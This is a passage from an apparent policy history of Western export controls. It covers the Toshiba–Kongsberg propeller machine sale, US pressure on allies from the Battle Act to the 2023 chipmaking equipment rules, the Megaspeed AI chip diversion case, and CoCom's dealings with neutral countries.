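On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied for an export permit from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which alone decided Japanese export licences. The company said it was exporting a two-axis machine, the TDP 70/110, for an electric power utility in Leningrad. CoCom's rules allowed the export of machines that simple. The TDP 70/110 did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, but no official questioned the application or noticed that a different machine left the country. Kongsberg gave the Norwegian authorities similar false information.

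Some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard near Leningrad. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times over eighteen months to install the four machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed none of this. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four smaller, five-axis propeller machines.

CoCom's members had a procedure for checking deliveries, designed to stop diversion through third countries. The importer's government issued a certificate before shipment, then confirmed that the goods had arrived and promised that nobody would re-export them without permission. The procedure could not catch Toshiba Machine, which shipped openly to the Soviet Union and lied about the product. An engineer who compared the machine with its permit could have exposed the fraud, but Japan did not usually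 make such checks. The National Academies described a relationship based largely on trust, in which officials expected companies to fill in their applications honestly.

The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri reported in May 1987 that a MITI memo had explained to Toshiba Machine how to get around CoCom's rules. If the report was right, officials had done worse than trust the company, and better inspection alone would not have fixed the problem.

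### The informer and the delay

According to Japanese officials, the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sale unless someone paid him. Nobody did, and he allegedly wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. Either way, the Soviets had the machines before any member government started to investigate.

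American officials complained to Japan and Norway, whose investigators then confirmed the deception. Toshiba Machine's managers burned incriminating documents when they learned that the two governments had found out. A Detroit newspaper published the story in late April 1987, about sixteen months after the informer's threat. The Japanese government announced its first penalties within a month.

### How much quieter did Soviet submarines become?

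One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years. He thought the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next fifteen to twenty years to make up the loss. By another estimate, modifying American detection equipment would cost more than $10 billion. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO used to be able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only 10.

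Japan disputed the American view of the damage, and there are good reasons to doubt the larger claims. The Soviet Union had made its own advances in making submarines quieter. US News & World Report wrote in 1987 that the new Soviet Mike, Sierra and Akula submarines were 100 times quieter than older ones. Soviet yards launched the first boats of all three types in 1983 and 1984, so their designs must have been well advanced before the Japanese machines were in use. Later boats may have had propellers from those machines, but a propeller is only one source of a submarine's noise.

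American officials also changed their minds about which machines had done the harm. By June 1987 they believed that the Soviets were using the five-axis machines from 1984 for submarine propellers and the larger nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If they were right, the sale began to affect submarines even later.

The Walker spy ring makes it harder to tell how much the sale helped the Soviets quiet their submarines. The Soviets learned from the ring how easily the Americans could hear them, which gave them a strong reason to make their submarines quieter with whatever tools they could get. The machines probably helped them make better propellers faster. But nobody has shown publicly that the sale saved them seven to ten years, and the officials who gave the estimates were also arguing for tighter controls.

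### What Japan and Norway did

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from all trade with fourteen communist countries for a year from 22 May 1987. The ban covered spare parts and servicing. Japan also barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to the Soviet bloc for three months and sent Wako Koeki a letter of reprimand. Toshiba Machine's president and three other executives resigned. At the start of July the chairman and president of the parent company resigned too, although there was no evidence that they had known about the sale.

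Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees for breaking Japan's foreign trade law. In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave two former executives suspended prison sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, then about $16,000. The fine was roughly a thousandth of the price of the four large machines.

The Japanese government raised the maximum prison sentence for breaking CoCom's rules from three years to five, and the maximum trade ban from one year to three. It also planned to increase the number of inspectors from 34 to 80, and set up a council to review exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. Companies such as Nissan formed their own compliance committees.

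Norway closed Kongsberg Trading and ended all support for the equipment it had delivered. Prosecutors charged the company's manager with giving false information to licensing officials, and the government began to review every Kongsberg export licence since 1970. It also proposed a law extending the time limit for prosecuting export violations from two years to ten. This sale had stayed hidden for about four years, longer than the old limit. Norway had only six licensing officials at the time, and the government planned to increase licensing staff by about 50 per cent and to carry out random checks of companies' internal procedures.

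The other members acted too, agreeing at a meeting in January 1988 to enforce the rules more strictly while shortening the control list (Tech Insider, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). Officials hoped this would persuade Congress to drop its plans for trade sanctions.

### The American penalties

The final penalties were much lighter than the ones Congress had first considered. In June 1987 the Senate voted to ban imports from Toshiba Corporation, Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk and the subsidiaries that had made the sale for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed the ban because it feared retaliation and thought punishing allied companies would make their governments less willing to work through CoCom. Large American companies also lobbied against it, including Apple, which depended on Toshiba for a printer.

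The resulting statute, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-418* (1988), treated the parent companies differently from their subsidiaries:

| Company | Role | Ban on imports into the US | Ban on US government contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Made the milling machines | 3 years | 3 years |
| Kongsberg Trading | Supplied the controllers | 3 years | 3 years |
| Toshiba Corporation | Parent company | None | 3 years |
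| Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | Parent company | None | 3 years |

Toshiba televisions and computers therefore stayed on sale in American shops. The Senate had proposed a general ban on Toshiba products, which some accounts wrongly describe as the law. The narrower sanctions that became law had exceptions for spare parts, routine servicing, components essential to American products and some defence supplies. They took effect on 28 December 1988 under an executive order reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*.

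Separate defence laws kept Toshiba products out of US military stores. The last ran until 28 December 1991 and exempted US-made microwave ovens, according to Justia's *Title 50, Appendix*.

The 1988 law also set penalties for future cases. If a foreign company broke CoCom's rules and seriously strengthened the Soviet armed forces, the president would have to ban imports from it and government contracts with it for two to five years. The ban would normally cover the company's parent and affiliates. The president could spare an innocent parent only if its home government already had an effective export control system, with adequate penalties, technical experts and trained investigators.

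That condition gave large companies a reason to want stricter enforcement at home. A parent company that had done nothing wrong could lose its American market because its government had been careless. The threat mattered much less to companies with few American customers. Kongsberg sold almost nothing in the United States apart from defence equipment, so an import ban cost it little.

### Who paid for enforcement

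In the findings of the 1988 law, Congress described CoCom as "only as strong as the national laws and enforcement" behind it. A government that enforced the rules strictly had to pay for inspectors, delay its honest exporters and give up sales that a less strict member might make. Every member shared the security benefit, however little it had done. Each government therefore had a reason to spend less on enforcement than the group needed.

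The four nine-axis machines in the propeller sale brought in at most about $20 million, while much of the military cost fell on the US Navy. Even if the $10 billion damage estimate was a hundred times too high, the damage was still five times the value of the sale. But the United States could not require an export license for the machines, because they contained no American goods or technology. As a speaker at a Heritage Foundation discussion said, Washington could do nothing directly to control a company like Toshiba before a sale and had to rely on Japan.

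Norway is harder to explain this way. It shared a border with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Northern Fleet was based close to its coast, so it stood to lose a good deal if the fleet's 141 submarines became harder to find. Its government also owned the company that supplied the controllers. Norway had six licensing officials, which suggests that export fraud was not a priority. A shared enemy made governments willing to join CoCom, but did not ensure that they would staff their licensing offices properly.

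Japan had allowed a questionable sale even when its officials knew what they were licensing. In the late 1970s Ishikawajima-Harima Heavy Industries sold the Soviet Union a floating dock for $48.6 million. It could lift 80,000 tons, more than any other floating dock in the Soviet Union. Japan's Defense Agency warned that the Soviet armed forces could use it, but MITI did not revoke the licence.

Toshiba also pointed to earlier French machine sales in its defence. One French case had come to light because an American company wanted to compete. In 1976 Cyril Bath, a machine tool maker, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused at first because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry. It changed its mind after learning that similar presses were available from France, and asked CoCom for an exception.

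Investigations then showed that French exporters had already shipped such presses without asking CoCom. France never admitted this, so the committee refused the American request on the grounds that there had been no comparable French sale. The Soviets got their presses, and the company that had followed the rules lost the order. The French sales support Toshiba Machine's complaint that members enforced the rules unevenly, though they involved different equipment and do not excuse its false papers.

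The members were also reluctant to accuse one another. Wrubel found that the United States had overlooked allied violations before 1987 because it feared confronting its partners might destroy CoCom. A member that exposed a violation would take most of the blame for the quarrel but share the benefits of better compliance with all the other members. This helps explain why Japan and Norway did not change their laws during years of quiet diplomacy but did so quickly after a newspaper story and a threat from Congress.

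### Megaspeed and the Entity List

Controls on AI chips depend on the same kind of enforcement, although American law now reaches further. It requires a licence for advanced chips sent to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule in May, more than two years after it took effect.

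Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is the most prominent current test. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials noticed that it was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the chips went to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and Commerce agents inspected its site and questioned its chief executive with the help of Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments published this timeline in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises it.

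On 23 November the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to American export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not say any diversion had taken place, and Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

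Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Reuters identified one of the other six companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

Accounts conflict on whether the investigation stalled. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry in 2025 after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators and said that a senior Commerce official had agreed to this. Commerce officials replied that no senior official had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) sets out both accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributed the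 pause to the Justice Department, which may simply have wanted to protect a criminal case.

The United States has more power over Megaspeed than it had over Toshiba Machine in 1981, because its export rules apply to Nvidia's chips after they leave the country. But its conflict of interest is now more like Japan's, because strict enforcement reduces a leading American company's sales. In the Toshiba case, the lost sales would have been Japanese and Norwegian. Still, the United States expects to gain much of the security benefit itself, so it has a stronger reason to enforce the rules than Japan had.

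American agents cannot search a data centre in Singapore on their own authority, so Washington still needs help abroad. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around American controls, and that investigations were continuing. The Entity List lets American officials act on a risk without waiting for a conviction. But they listed Megaspeed about seventeen months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it, so the listing mainly affects purchases from other suppliers.

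## Did American pressure on allies work?

Japan and Norway gave way to American pressure over the propeller-milling machines, but neither government had argued that the Soviets should have them. It is harder to pressure an ally that wants the sale to go ahead. Washington tried to stop such sales by threatening to cut off aid in the 1950s, penalizing European companies in 1982, and threatening extraterritorial controls on chipmaking equipment in the 2020s.

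### The Battle Act and American aid

The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951 is known as the Battle Act, after Laurie Battle, a congressman from Alabama. The House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 to 16, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on its passage.

Under the Act, *Public Law 213* (1951), an American official drew up a list of goods to embargo. An ally that knowingly let a listed item go to the Soviet bloc would lose all its American military, economic and financial aid. The president could make no exceptions for arms or atomic materials. For other listed goods, such as oil, ships and machinery for making weapons, he could continue the aid if ending it would "clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States", but he had to give six congressional committees his reasons.

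The lists took effect on 24 January 1952. On 7 July a Danish shipyard delivered a 13,000-ton oil tanker to the Soviet Union. Denmark did not dispute that the ship was strategic, but it had promised the delivery in a 1948 trade agreement, and the shipyard had signed its contract in 1949. American officials had argued forcefully that the Korean War overrode such promises.

Truman (1952), in *Letter to Committee Chairmen on the Need for Continuing Aid to Denmark*, explained why he did not punish Denmark for delivering a tanker to the Soviets. Denmark controlled the Soviet submarines' route out of the Baltic, and the United States had air bases in Greenland. Without American aid, Denmark would also have had to buy more coal and potash from the East, and ships were the best thing it could offer in return. Cutting off aid would therefore probably have sent the Soviets more tankers.

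Truman had already continued aid to the Netherlands, which allowed oil drilling equipment to go to Poland, and to Italy, which allowed a grinding machine to go to Romania. In December 1952 he also continued aid to Britain, France and Italy after they shipped $2.5 million of goods, including ball bearings and rolling mill equipment. In his letter to Congress, he compared that sum with a $25 billion American investment in Western defence (Truman Library, 1952). Eisenhower continued aid to France, West Germany, Norway and Britain in August 1953, and approved another group of exceptions in March 1954.

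Presidents made at least ten exceptions to the Battle Act's aid cutoff in its first two years, counting each country separately. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* notes that the United States never ended an ally's aid under the Act. Congress repealed it in 1979.

The threat may still have prevented some sales. In 1952 Washington asked Western European governments to freeze deliveries they had promised before the lists took effect, and after a joint review they dropped about a quarter of them. In 1952 and 1953, countries receiving American aid knowingly permitted about $15 million of embargoed shipments, compared with $2.7 billion in total non-communist exports to the Soviet bloc. About three quarters of the embargoed shipments came from old commitments. Washington did not penalize the countries for any of them, including the roughly $4 million that did not come from old commitments.

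It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the Act. CoCom's embargo list had grown from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 in November 1951, before the Act's own lists took effect. The Korean War better explains most of that growth, although earlier American laws had already linked aid to export controls. Publicity may also have restrained allies. The State Department's reports to Congress listed the country, product and value of each excepted shipment, which could embarrass an ally even when its aid was safe.

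American aid also became less useful as a threat, as figures in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* show:

| Western Europe, millions of dollars | 1949 | 1952 | 1953 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economic aid | 6,276 | 1,349 | 1,265 | 464 |
| American military aid | none | 1,014 | 2,867 | 1,541 |
| Trade with Eastern Europe, both ways | 1,844 | 1,738 | 1,700 | 2,458 |

By 1953 most American aid to the allies was military. Cutting it off would have weakened the forces the United States was counting on in a European war, and the allies knew that.

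### The Siberian gas pipeline

Thirty years later, the dispute was over a pipeline running about 4,500 kilometres from the Urengoy gas field in western Siberia to the Soviet Union's western border. Western European governments wanted to rely less on Middle Eastern oil. Their banks would lend money for the project, their companies would supply pipe and machinery, and the Soviets would repay the loans by selling gas.

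In the autumn of 1981 Soviet buyers ordered equipment for 41 compressor stations, which keep gas moving through a pipeline, from Mannesmann of West Germany, Creusot-Loire of France and Nuovo Pignone of Italy. The stations needed about 125 turbines of a General Electric design. Nuovo Pignone, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and John Brown in Scotland were to build them around rotors from General Electric's American factories. Alsthom-Atlantique of France was also licensed to make the rotors. Ruhrgas, the West German gas importer, signed its contract to buy Soviet gas in November.

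The Reagan administration thought the pipeline would make Western Europe vulnerable to Soviet pressure and earn Moscow hard currency for its armed forces. It was still trying to persuade the allies of this when Poland's communist government declared martial law in December.

Reagan announced sanctions on the Soviet Union on 29 December. American companies already needed licences to sell it equipment for finding and producing oil and gas, and he extended the requirement to refining and transmission equipment, including the rotors. The rule also applied to American equipment that had already left the United States under existing contracts, according to International Business-Government Counsellors' *National Security and Foreign Policy Export Controls* (1990), a consultants' paper for the National Academy of Sciences. But the rule did not stop Alsthom from making rotors in France, and in January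 1982 Gaz de France signed its own contract for Soviet gas.

In June Reagan asked the other Western leaders at Versailles to limit cheap credit to Moscow. The leaders later disagreed publicly about what they had accepted. Two weeks after the summit, he extended the sanctions to foreign affiliates of American companies and to foreign companies using American patents and licences. The Congressional Research Service's *The Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982) dates the change to 22 June. The extended sanctions covered technology that companies had acquired before any restriction existed. Alsthom had obtained its licence legally but now needed American permission to use it for the Soviet order.

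### European governments order delivery

The European Community submitted a legal protest that August. A state may normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do abroad. The Community argued that companies founded in its member states were neither on American territory nor American nationals, even if they had an American parent, American shareholders or an American licence.

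European governments also acted to protect the contracts. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid four companies, including John Brown, from obeying the American order. Margaret Thatcher, normally Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, to deliver compressors for the pipeline. The West German and Italian governments told their companies to honour the contracts.

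Dresser France shipped its first compressors in late August. The US Commerce Department responded by cutting off the company and Creusot-Loire from all American goods, services and technology. Within about a week, Reagan softened the penalties to avoid a serious breach with the allies, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* reported. The penalties now covered only oil and gas equipment and technology. That autumn, the department applied this narrower ban to the Italian, British and West German suppliers as they went ahead with deliveries.

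A Dutch court took up the same question in a smaller case. A French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help prospectors find oil and gas. Sensor refused to supply them, saying it had to respect the June embargo, and the French company sued, according to the legal study site Quimbee.

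The court ruled on 17 September in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* and ordered Sensor to deliver. It considered three possible grounds for applying the American rule:

- **Nationality:** Sensor was a Dutch company because its owners had founded it under Dutch law.
- **Protection of the state:** A government may sometimes punish foreign conduct that threatens its security, but a foreign policy protest did not meet that test.
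- **Effects at home:** The sale of Dutch goods to the Soviet Union did no direct harm inside the United States.

The ruling came from one judge in urgent proceedings, so it settled little in international law. But it left Sensor unable to obey both Washington and the Dutch court, and obeying the court exposed it to American penalties.

### The withdrawal and what each side gained

George Shultz, who became secretary of state that July, tried to end the dispute through broader talks on East–West trade. According to minutes in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, he told a National Security Council meeting on 9 November that the allies had been careful not to discuss the pipeline sanctions with him. He said the common ground they had found let them feel that they "had not been negotiating with the United States under duress". Reagan wrote in his diary that night that the agreement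 was "more effective than our pipe line sanctions", so he would lift the sanctions (*Diary Entry*, 1982).

He announced this in a radio address on 13 November (Reagan Library, 1982). The allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to monitor lending to Moscow and harmonise export credit. Reagan called it "a victory for all the allies". The day before, he had asked them for a common public line in a letter that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation also holds. France announced at once that it was not a party to the agreement. When a reporter told Reagan that the Europeans "gave up pretty much nothing", he denied it (Reagan Library transcript).

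American pressure did not stop the pipeline. The Europeans kept their contracts, their suppliers escaped further penalties, and Soviet gas deliveries under the new contracts began in 1984, roughly on schedule. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

Washington had more success influencing future policy. In May 1983 the members of the International Energy Agency, an organisation of oil-importing countries, agreed to avoid relying too heavily on any one gas supplier. European buyers later signed a large contract for Norwegian gas from the Troll field. In 1984 CoCom extended its controls on software and telecommunications equipment, though it also lifted controls on less powerful computers. But the allies refused to put oil and gas equipment under a general embargo.

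The sanctions only partly explain these changes. CoCom had already become stricter with the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan, well before Reagan extended the sanctions to European companies. The sanctions arguably got the allies to negotiate and gave Reagan something to trade away, but the allies agreed mostly to studies and future restraint, which were much smaller concessions than breaking a contract would have been.

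The dispute also weakened the president's power over export controls. American companies had lost orders to foreign competitors, and in 1985 Congress limited presidents' power to apply new foreign policy controls to existing contracts. Washington lifted the older controls on oil and gas production equipment in 1987. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, said their economic burden "clearly outweighed their intended benefits", according to International Business-Government Counsellors.

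### The 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment

American pressure on the Netherlands began with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In 2019, after lobbying from Washington, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to send one to a Chinese customer. ASML has never delivered one to China. The government relied on a licence requirement already in Dutch law and did not announce a new policy or name a target.

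With the October 2022 rules, American demands became much broader, and officials wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict older lithography machines and other tools as well. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". "There are hammers in the background," he said, meaning American extraterritorial controls, though using them would have done serious diplomatic damage. He was describing his own side's tactics, and a Dutch official might remember the talks differently.

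The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and each ally then wrote its own rules.

| | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| In force | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Coverage | 23 types of equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning | ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines and some deposition tools |
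| Treatment of China | Not named, but outside the group of countries with easier licensing | Not named, and the rules apply to all destinations outside the EU |

The Dutch government gave its own reasons for the controls, including the risk of military use and a wish to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan accepted every American request. Japan resisted controls on chemicals, a major Japanese export to China. When Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for older lithography machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved.

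The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders as other customers postponed theirs, so not all of the increase was a response to the new rules, but the buyers had good reason to want those orders quickly. ASML also held Dutch licences to keep shipping some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023. The Dutch government revoked part of one licence shortly before it expired, which affected only a few customers.

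The clearest sign that threats worked came in September 2024, when the Dutch introduced their own licence requirement for two of ASML's older immersion lithography models. In October 2023 the United States had set its de minimis threshold for certain lithography equipment at zero, so ASML needed an American licence to ship those models to advanced Chinese factories. After the Dutch change, ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch response took eleven months, but it is what supporters of the MATCH Act would expect.

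Servicing has been harder to settle. Chinese customers bought maintenance and software updates along with ASML's machines, so an order to stop would force ASML to break its contracts. The second Trump administration has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese over servicing. CSIS describes both governments' steps on sales and servicing as significant, often discreet, and only partly a response to American pressure.

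### When allies complied

| | Battle Act | Pipeline | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American leverage | Military and economic aid | Parts, licences and access to American goods | Parts, technology and access to American customers |
| Allied dependence on the target | Coal, grain and timber | Gas, and orders for struggling factories | Chinese sales and critical minerals |
| Existing contracts | Allies dropped about a quarter of the deliveries | Governments ordered firms to fulfil them | Many sales went ahead before the rules took effect |
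| Shared threat | Strong | Strong, but not over the pipeline | Stronger in Japan than in the Netherlands |
| Result | Some restraint, no loss of aid | Defiance, then limited promises | Partial controls after a delay |

Whether American pressure worked depended more on how much each side could bear to lose than on whether they shared an enemy. In 1982 the allies feared the Soviet Union but still defied Washington, because they did not think that buying Soviet gas made them less safe. In 2023 the Dutch complied with American pressure even though China posed no direct military threat to them.

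Washington's threat to cut off aid in 1952 was hard to believe because doing so would have damaged NATO. In 1982 Washington could punish European companies, but it could not recover rotors already in Europe or easily stop French factories from making more. It has more leverage over ASML through the company's American suppliers than through its American sales, because ASML cannot quickly replace the American parts it depends on. According to CSIS, the United States provided about 16 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 and China 27 per cent.

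In all three cases, allies resisted most when asked to break signed contracts. Breaking a contract hurts a government's own company and its reputation as a trading partner, while a rule about future sales spreads the loss more thinly. Allies also conceded more when they could present the decision as their own. The Dutch let a licence lapse in 2019 and wrote their own rules in 2023. When Congress proposed to write the rules for them in the 2026 MATCH Act, the Dutch cabinet and parliament united against it.

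European governments defeated the pipeline sanctions in 1982 by ordering their companies to deliver, which forced Washington to choose between punishing allied industry and backing down. The United States has also threatened ASML, but the Dutch government has never ordered the company to supply a Chinese customer against American wishes. If it did, ASML would be caught between two governments, as Dresser France was, and would have far more to lose from an American penalty, though American chipmakers would suffer too.

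Dutch and Japanese cabinet papers from late 2022 would help show how much American pressure mattered. If ministers already planned similar controls, Washington may only have changed the timing. Licensing records would show whether the two governments refuse sales as firmly as their published rules suggest. For 1982, historians can compare the November agreement with what the allies had been willing to offer at Versailles, before Reagan extended the sanctions. The strongest evidence would come if Washington withdrew its threat for several years, because any controls that survived would have Dutch and Japanese support of their own.

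## Could countries outside CoCom be brought in?

CoCom's members were never the only countries that could supply the Soviet bloc. Sweden and Switzerland, which had stayed out of the Second World War, could make many of the goods that members had stopped selling. Traders there could also buy restricted goods from a member country and send them on to the bloc. In the early 1950s Czechoslovak officials tried hard to get embargoed goods through both countries.

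These sales also weakened controls within CoCom, because European governments resisted listing an item that communist buyers could get elsewhere. CoCom therefore needed some understanding with the neutrals, though the political economist Klaus Knorr went too far when he concluded, "Once there are holes in the embargo, futility is a foregone conclusion." A buyer who has to use a middleman usually pays more, waits longer and may get no spare parts.

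### Switzerland and Sweden

The Cold War was not legally a war, so international law did not restrict a neutral country's trade during it. Sweden and Switzerland could have joined CoCom, but both argued that membership was incompatible with neutrality. In 1949 the Swiss warned that if their talks with Washington became public, they would have to deny any intention of cooperating.

*No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) found that Western Europe's neutral states all eventually gave in and cooperated with CoCom, though most first tried to defend their right to stay out of the embargo. It drew on American, British, Swedish, Finnish and CoCom archives, along with other historians' studies of single countries. Finland was among the states that cooperated, although Gunnar Adler-Karlsson had believed its relationship with the Soviet Union made this unthinkable. He wrote the first full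 history of the embargo in 1968, when the government files were still closed.

Switzerland sold little to communist countries, but the trade let it show that it treated both sides alike. After CoCom's members approached it, Switzerland began to control imports and re-exports and promised to keep its strategic exports to the East at a "normal" level, meaning roughly that of 1949–50. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss purchases of American goods.

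In December 1950 the National Security Council ordered a review of trade with the Soviet bloc, especially by countries that received American aid. One result was a paper by the Special Committee on East–West Trade, *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*. But Switzerland took no Marshall Plan aid, so the United States put pressure on it mainly through export licences.

Harold Linder of the State Department went to Bern in July 1951 to get a stricter promise. The first meeting went badly, according to his report, which Patterson, the American minister there, sent to Washington on 4 July. The Swiss had contacted about 900 companies but brought figures for only part of the list. They said nobody had officially given them the rest of the list, but the Americans doubted this. Linder estimated that the Swiss idea of normal trade would let exports in 1951 reach twice the 1949–50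 level and four times the 1947–48 level.

Linder wanted the Swiss to export none of the listed goods, not even under a quota. The Swiss replied that an embargo was "impossible" in their position. When one of them asked what would happen to Switzerland's applications for American goods, Linder said he could not recommend approving them. Later that day the Swiss asked to meet again the next morning.

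They reached a compromise that month, known as the Hotz–Linder agreement after Linder and Jean Hotz, the head of the Swiss trade division. Switzerland would cut exports of many strategic goods from a "normal" to an "essential" level, which was slightly less strict than CoCom's own rules. The two sides made the agreement orally. The historian Sacha Zala told the Swiss news service SWI (2024) that Switzerland avoided a formal treaty to remain officially neutral, although it had in effect sided with the West.

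The Swiss government already distinguished "political" agreements, which it thought neutrality ruled out, from "technical" ones, which it could accept. On that basis, it had stayed out of the United Nations but taken part in the Marshall Plan. It could describe its export controls as its own policy, and it later maintained that neutrality covered only political and military matters.

Sweden gave way in two stages. In October 1950 it agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union, and said it sold Swedish war materials only to traditional customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. The United States wanted more and began to limit and delay sales of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, a Swedish state secretary who later led the United Nations, unofficially agreed with the American ambassador that Sweden would also avoid selling its own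 strategic goods to communist countries where possible.

The wording "where possible" gave Sweden plenty of discretion, but at least one company took the policy seriously. SKF, the Swedish ball bearing maker, had come under direct American pressure, and according to Jensen-Eriksen it limited its eastern trade more than its competitors in CoCom countries did. Still, American officials complained in the late 1950s and early 1960s that goods sent to Sweden were ending up in the Soviet bloc, and they asked many Swedish companies to stop selling embargoed American electronics there.

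### Austria and Finland

Austria and Finland had less freedom to cooperate. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955. Finland bordered the Soviet Union and had to send it large war reparations until 1952. Those deliveries became the basis of a much bigger trade with the Soviets. Western governments also worried that strict controls would damage both economies, help local communists and push the two countries towards Moscow.

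CoCom's members therefore let Austria and Finland buy what they needed for normal peacetime use. They mostly refused to sell munitions, checked other shipments for signs of diversion and reported their strategic exports to CoCom's secretariat. American screening committees in Vienna and Helsinki monitored shipments from the United States, with quiet help from local officials.

Neither Austria nor Finland had to change its policy publicly. Austria and the United States had set up joint checks in 1948, before Austria declared its neutrality. Finland made no agreement with Washington, not even an unofficial one. Instead, American diplomats built relationships with Finnish officials and industrialists and gradually came to trust them. Early in 1950 the United States told CoCom that it had found no evidence that American strategic goods sold to Finland had gone further east.

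Finland would not stop selling the Soviets strategic goods that it produced itself, including tankers and copper. CoCom never changed the Finns' minds, but it removed many of these goods from its lists in 1954 and 1958, so the disagreement mattered less by the end of the decade. Austria's cooperation became less useful after December 1955, when it liberalised its trade and its government could no longer closely monitor imports and exports.

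American pressure explains only part of this cooperation. A British diplomat suspected that the Swiss, besides wanting to protect their trade with the West, were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". Ireland had little trade with the Eastern bloc to give up, so export controls were an easy way for its politicians to show that they opposed communism.

### How import certificates worked

The Swiss told Linder that their import certificates would prevent re-exports. CoCom's members and several cooperating countries used the same basic system:

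1. A company that wanted to import a controlled product applied to its own government for an import certificate. It promised to bring the product into the country and not to send it elsewhere without permission.
2. The government checked the application and certified it.
3. The importer sent the certificate to the foreign seller, who attached it to an application for an export licence.
4. The seller's government granted the licence, and the seller shipped the product.
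5. When the product arrived, the importer could ask its government for a delivery verification, a document confirming that the goods had entered the country.
6. The importer sent this to the seller, who gave it to the licensing office. If it never came, officials knew that something might be wrong.

In this way, each government could check on a company it had no legal power over. The importer also became answerable to its own authorities. This mattered because, as Galeev and Sastry note, the United States was the only one of CoCom's seventeen members to impose re-export controls. Most others had little control over a product once it had left the country.

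The controls were weakest after delivery. A company could import a computer honestly, keep it for a month and sell it to someone else. A government could also certify a front company without knowing who controlled it. Many countries issued no certificates, so for sales there an exporting government might have only the buyer's statement about how it would use the goods.

### The VAX computers

Richard Müller, a West German businessman, exploited these gaps in 1983. He used a front company in South Africa, which was not a CoCom member, to buy VAX-11/782 computers and related equipment made by Digital Equipment Corporation. American officials licensed the export to South Africa. The equipment went there and then by sea to Europe, on its way to the Soviet Union.

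In November, West German customs officers seized some of the containers from a Swedish ship in Hamburg. The ship went on to Helsingborg in Sweden, where Swedish officers seized more.

A delivery verification would not have exposed the plan, because the computers reached the country named on the licence. To discover it, officials would have had to investigate the buyer or visit the site later. Licensing therefore failed in this case, but it is much less clear that cooperation with neutrals did, since Swedish customs helped stop the shipment.

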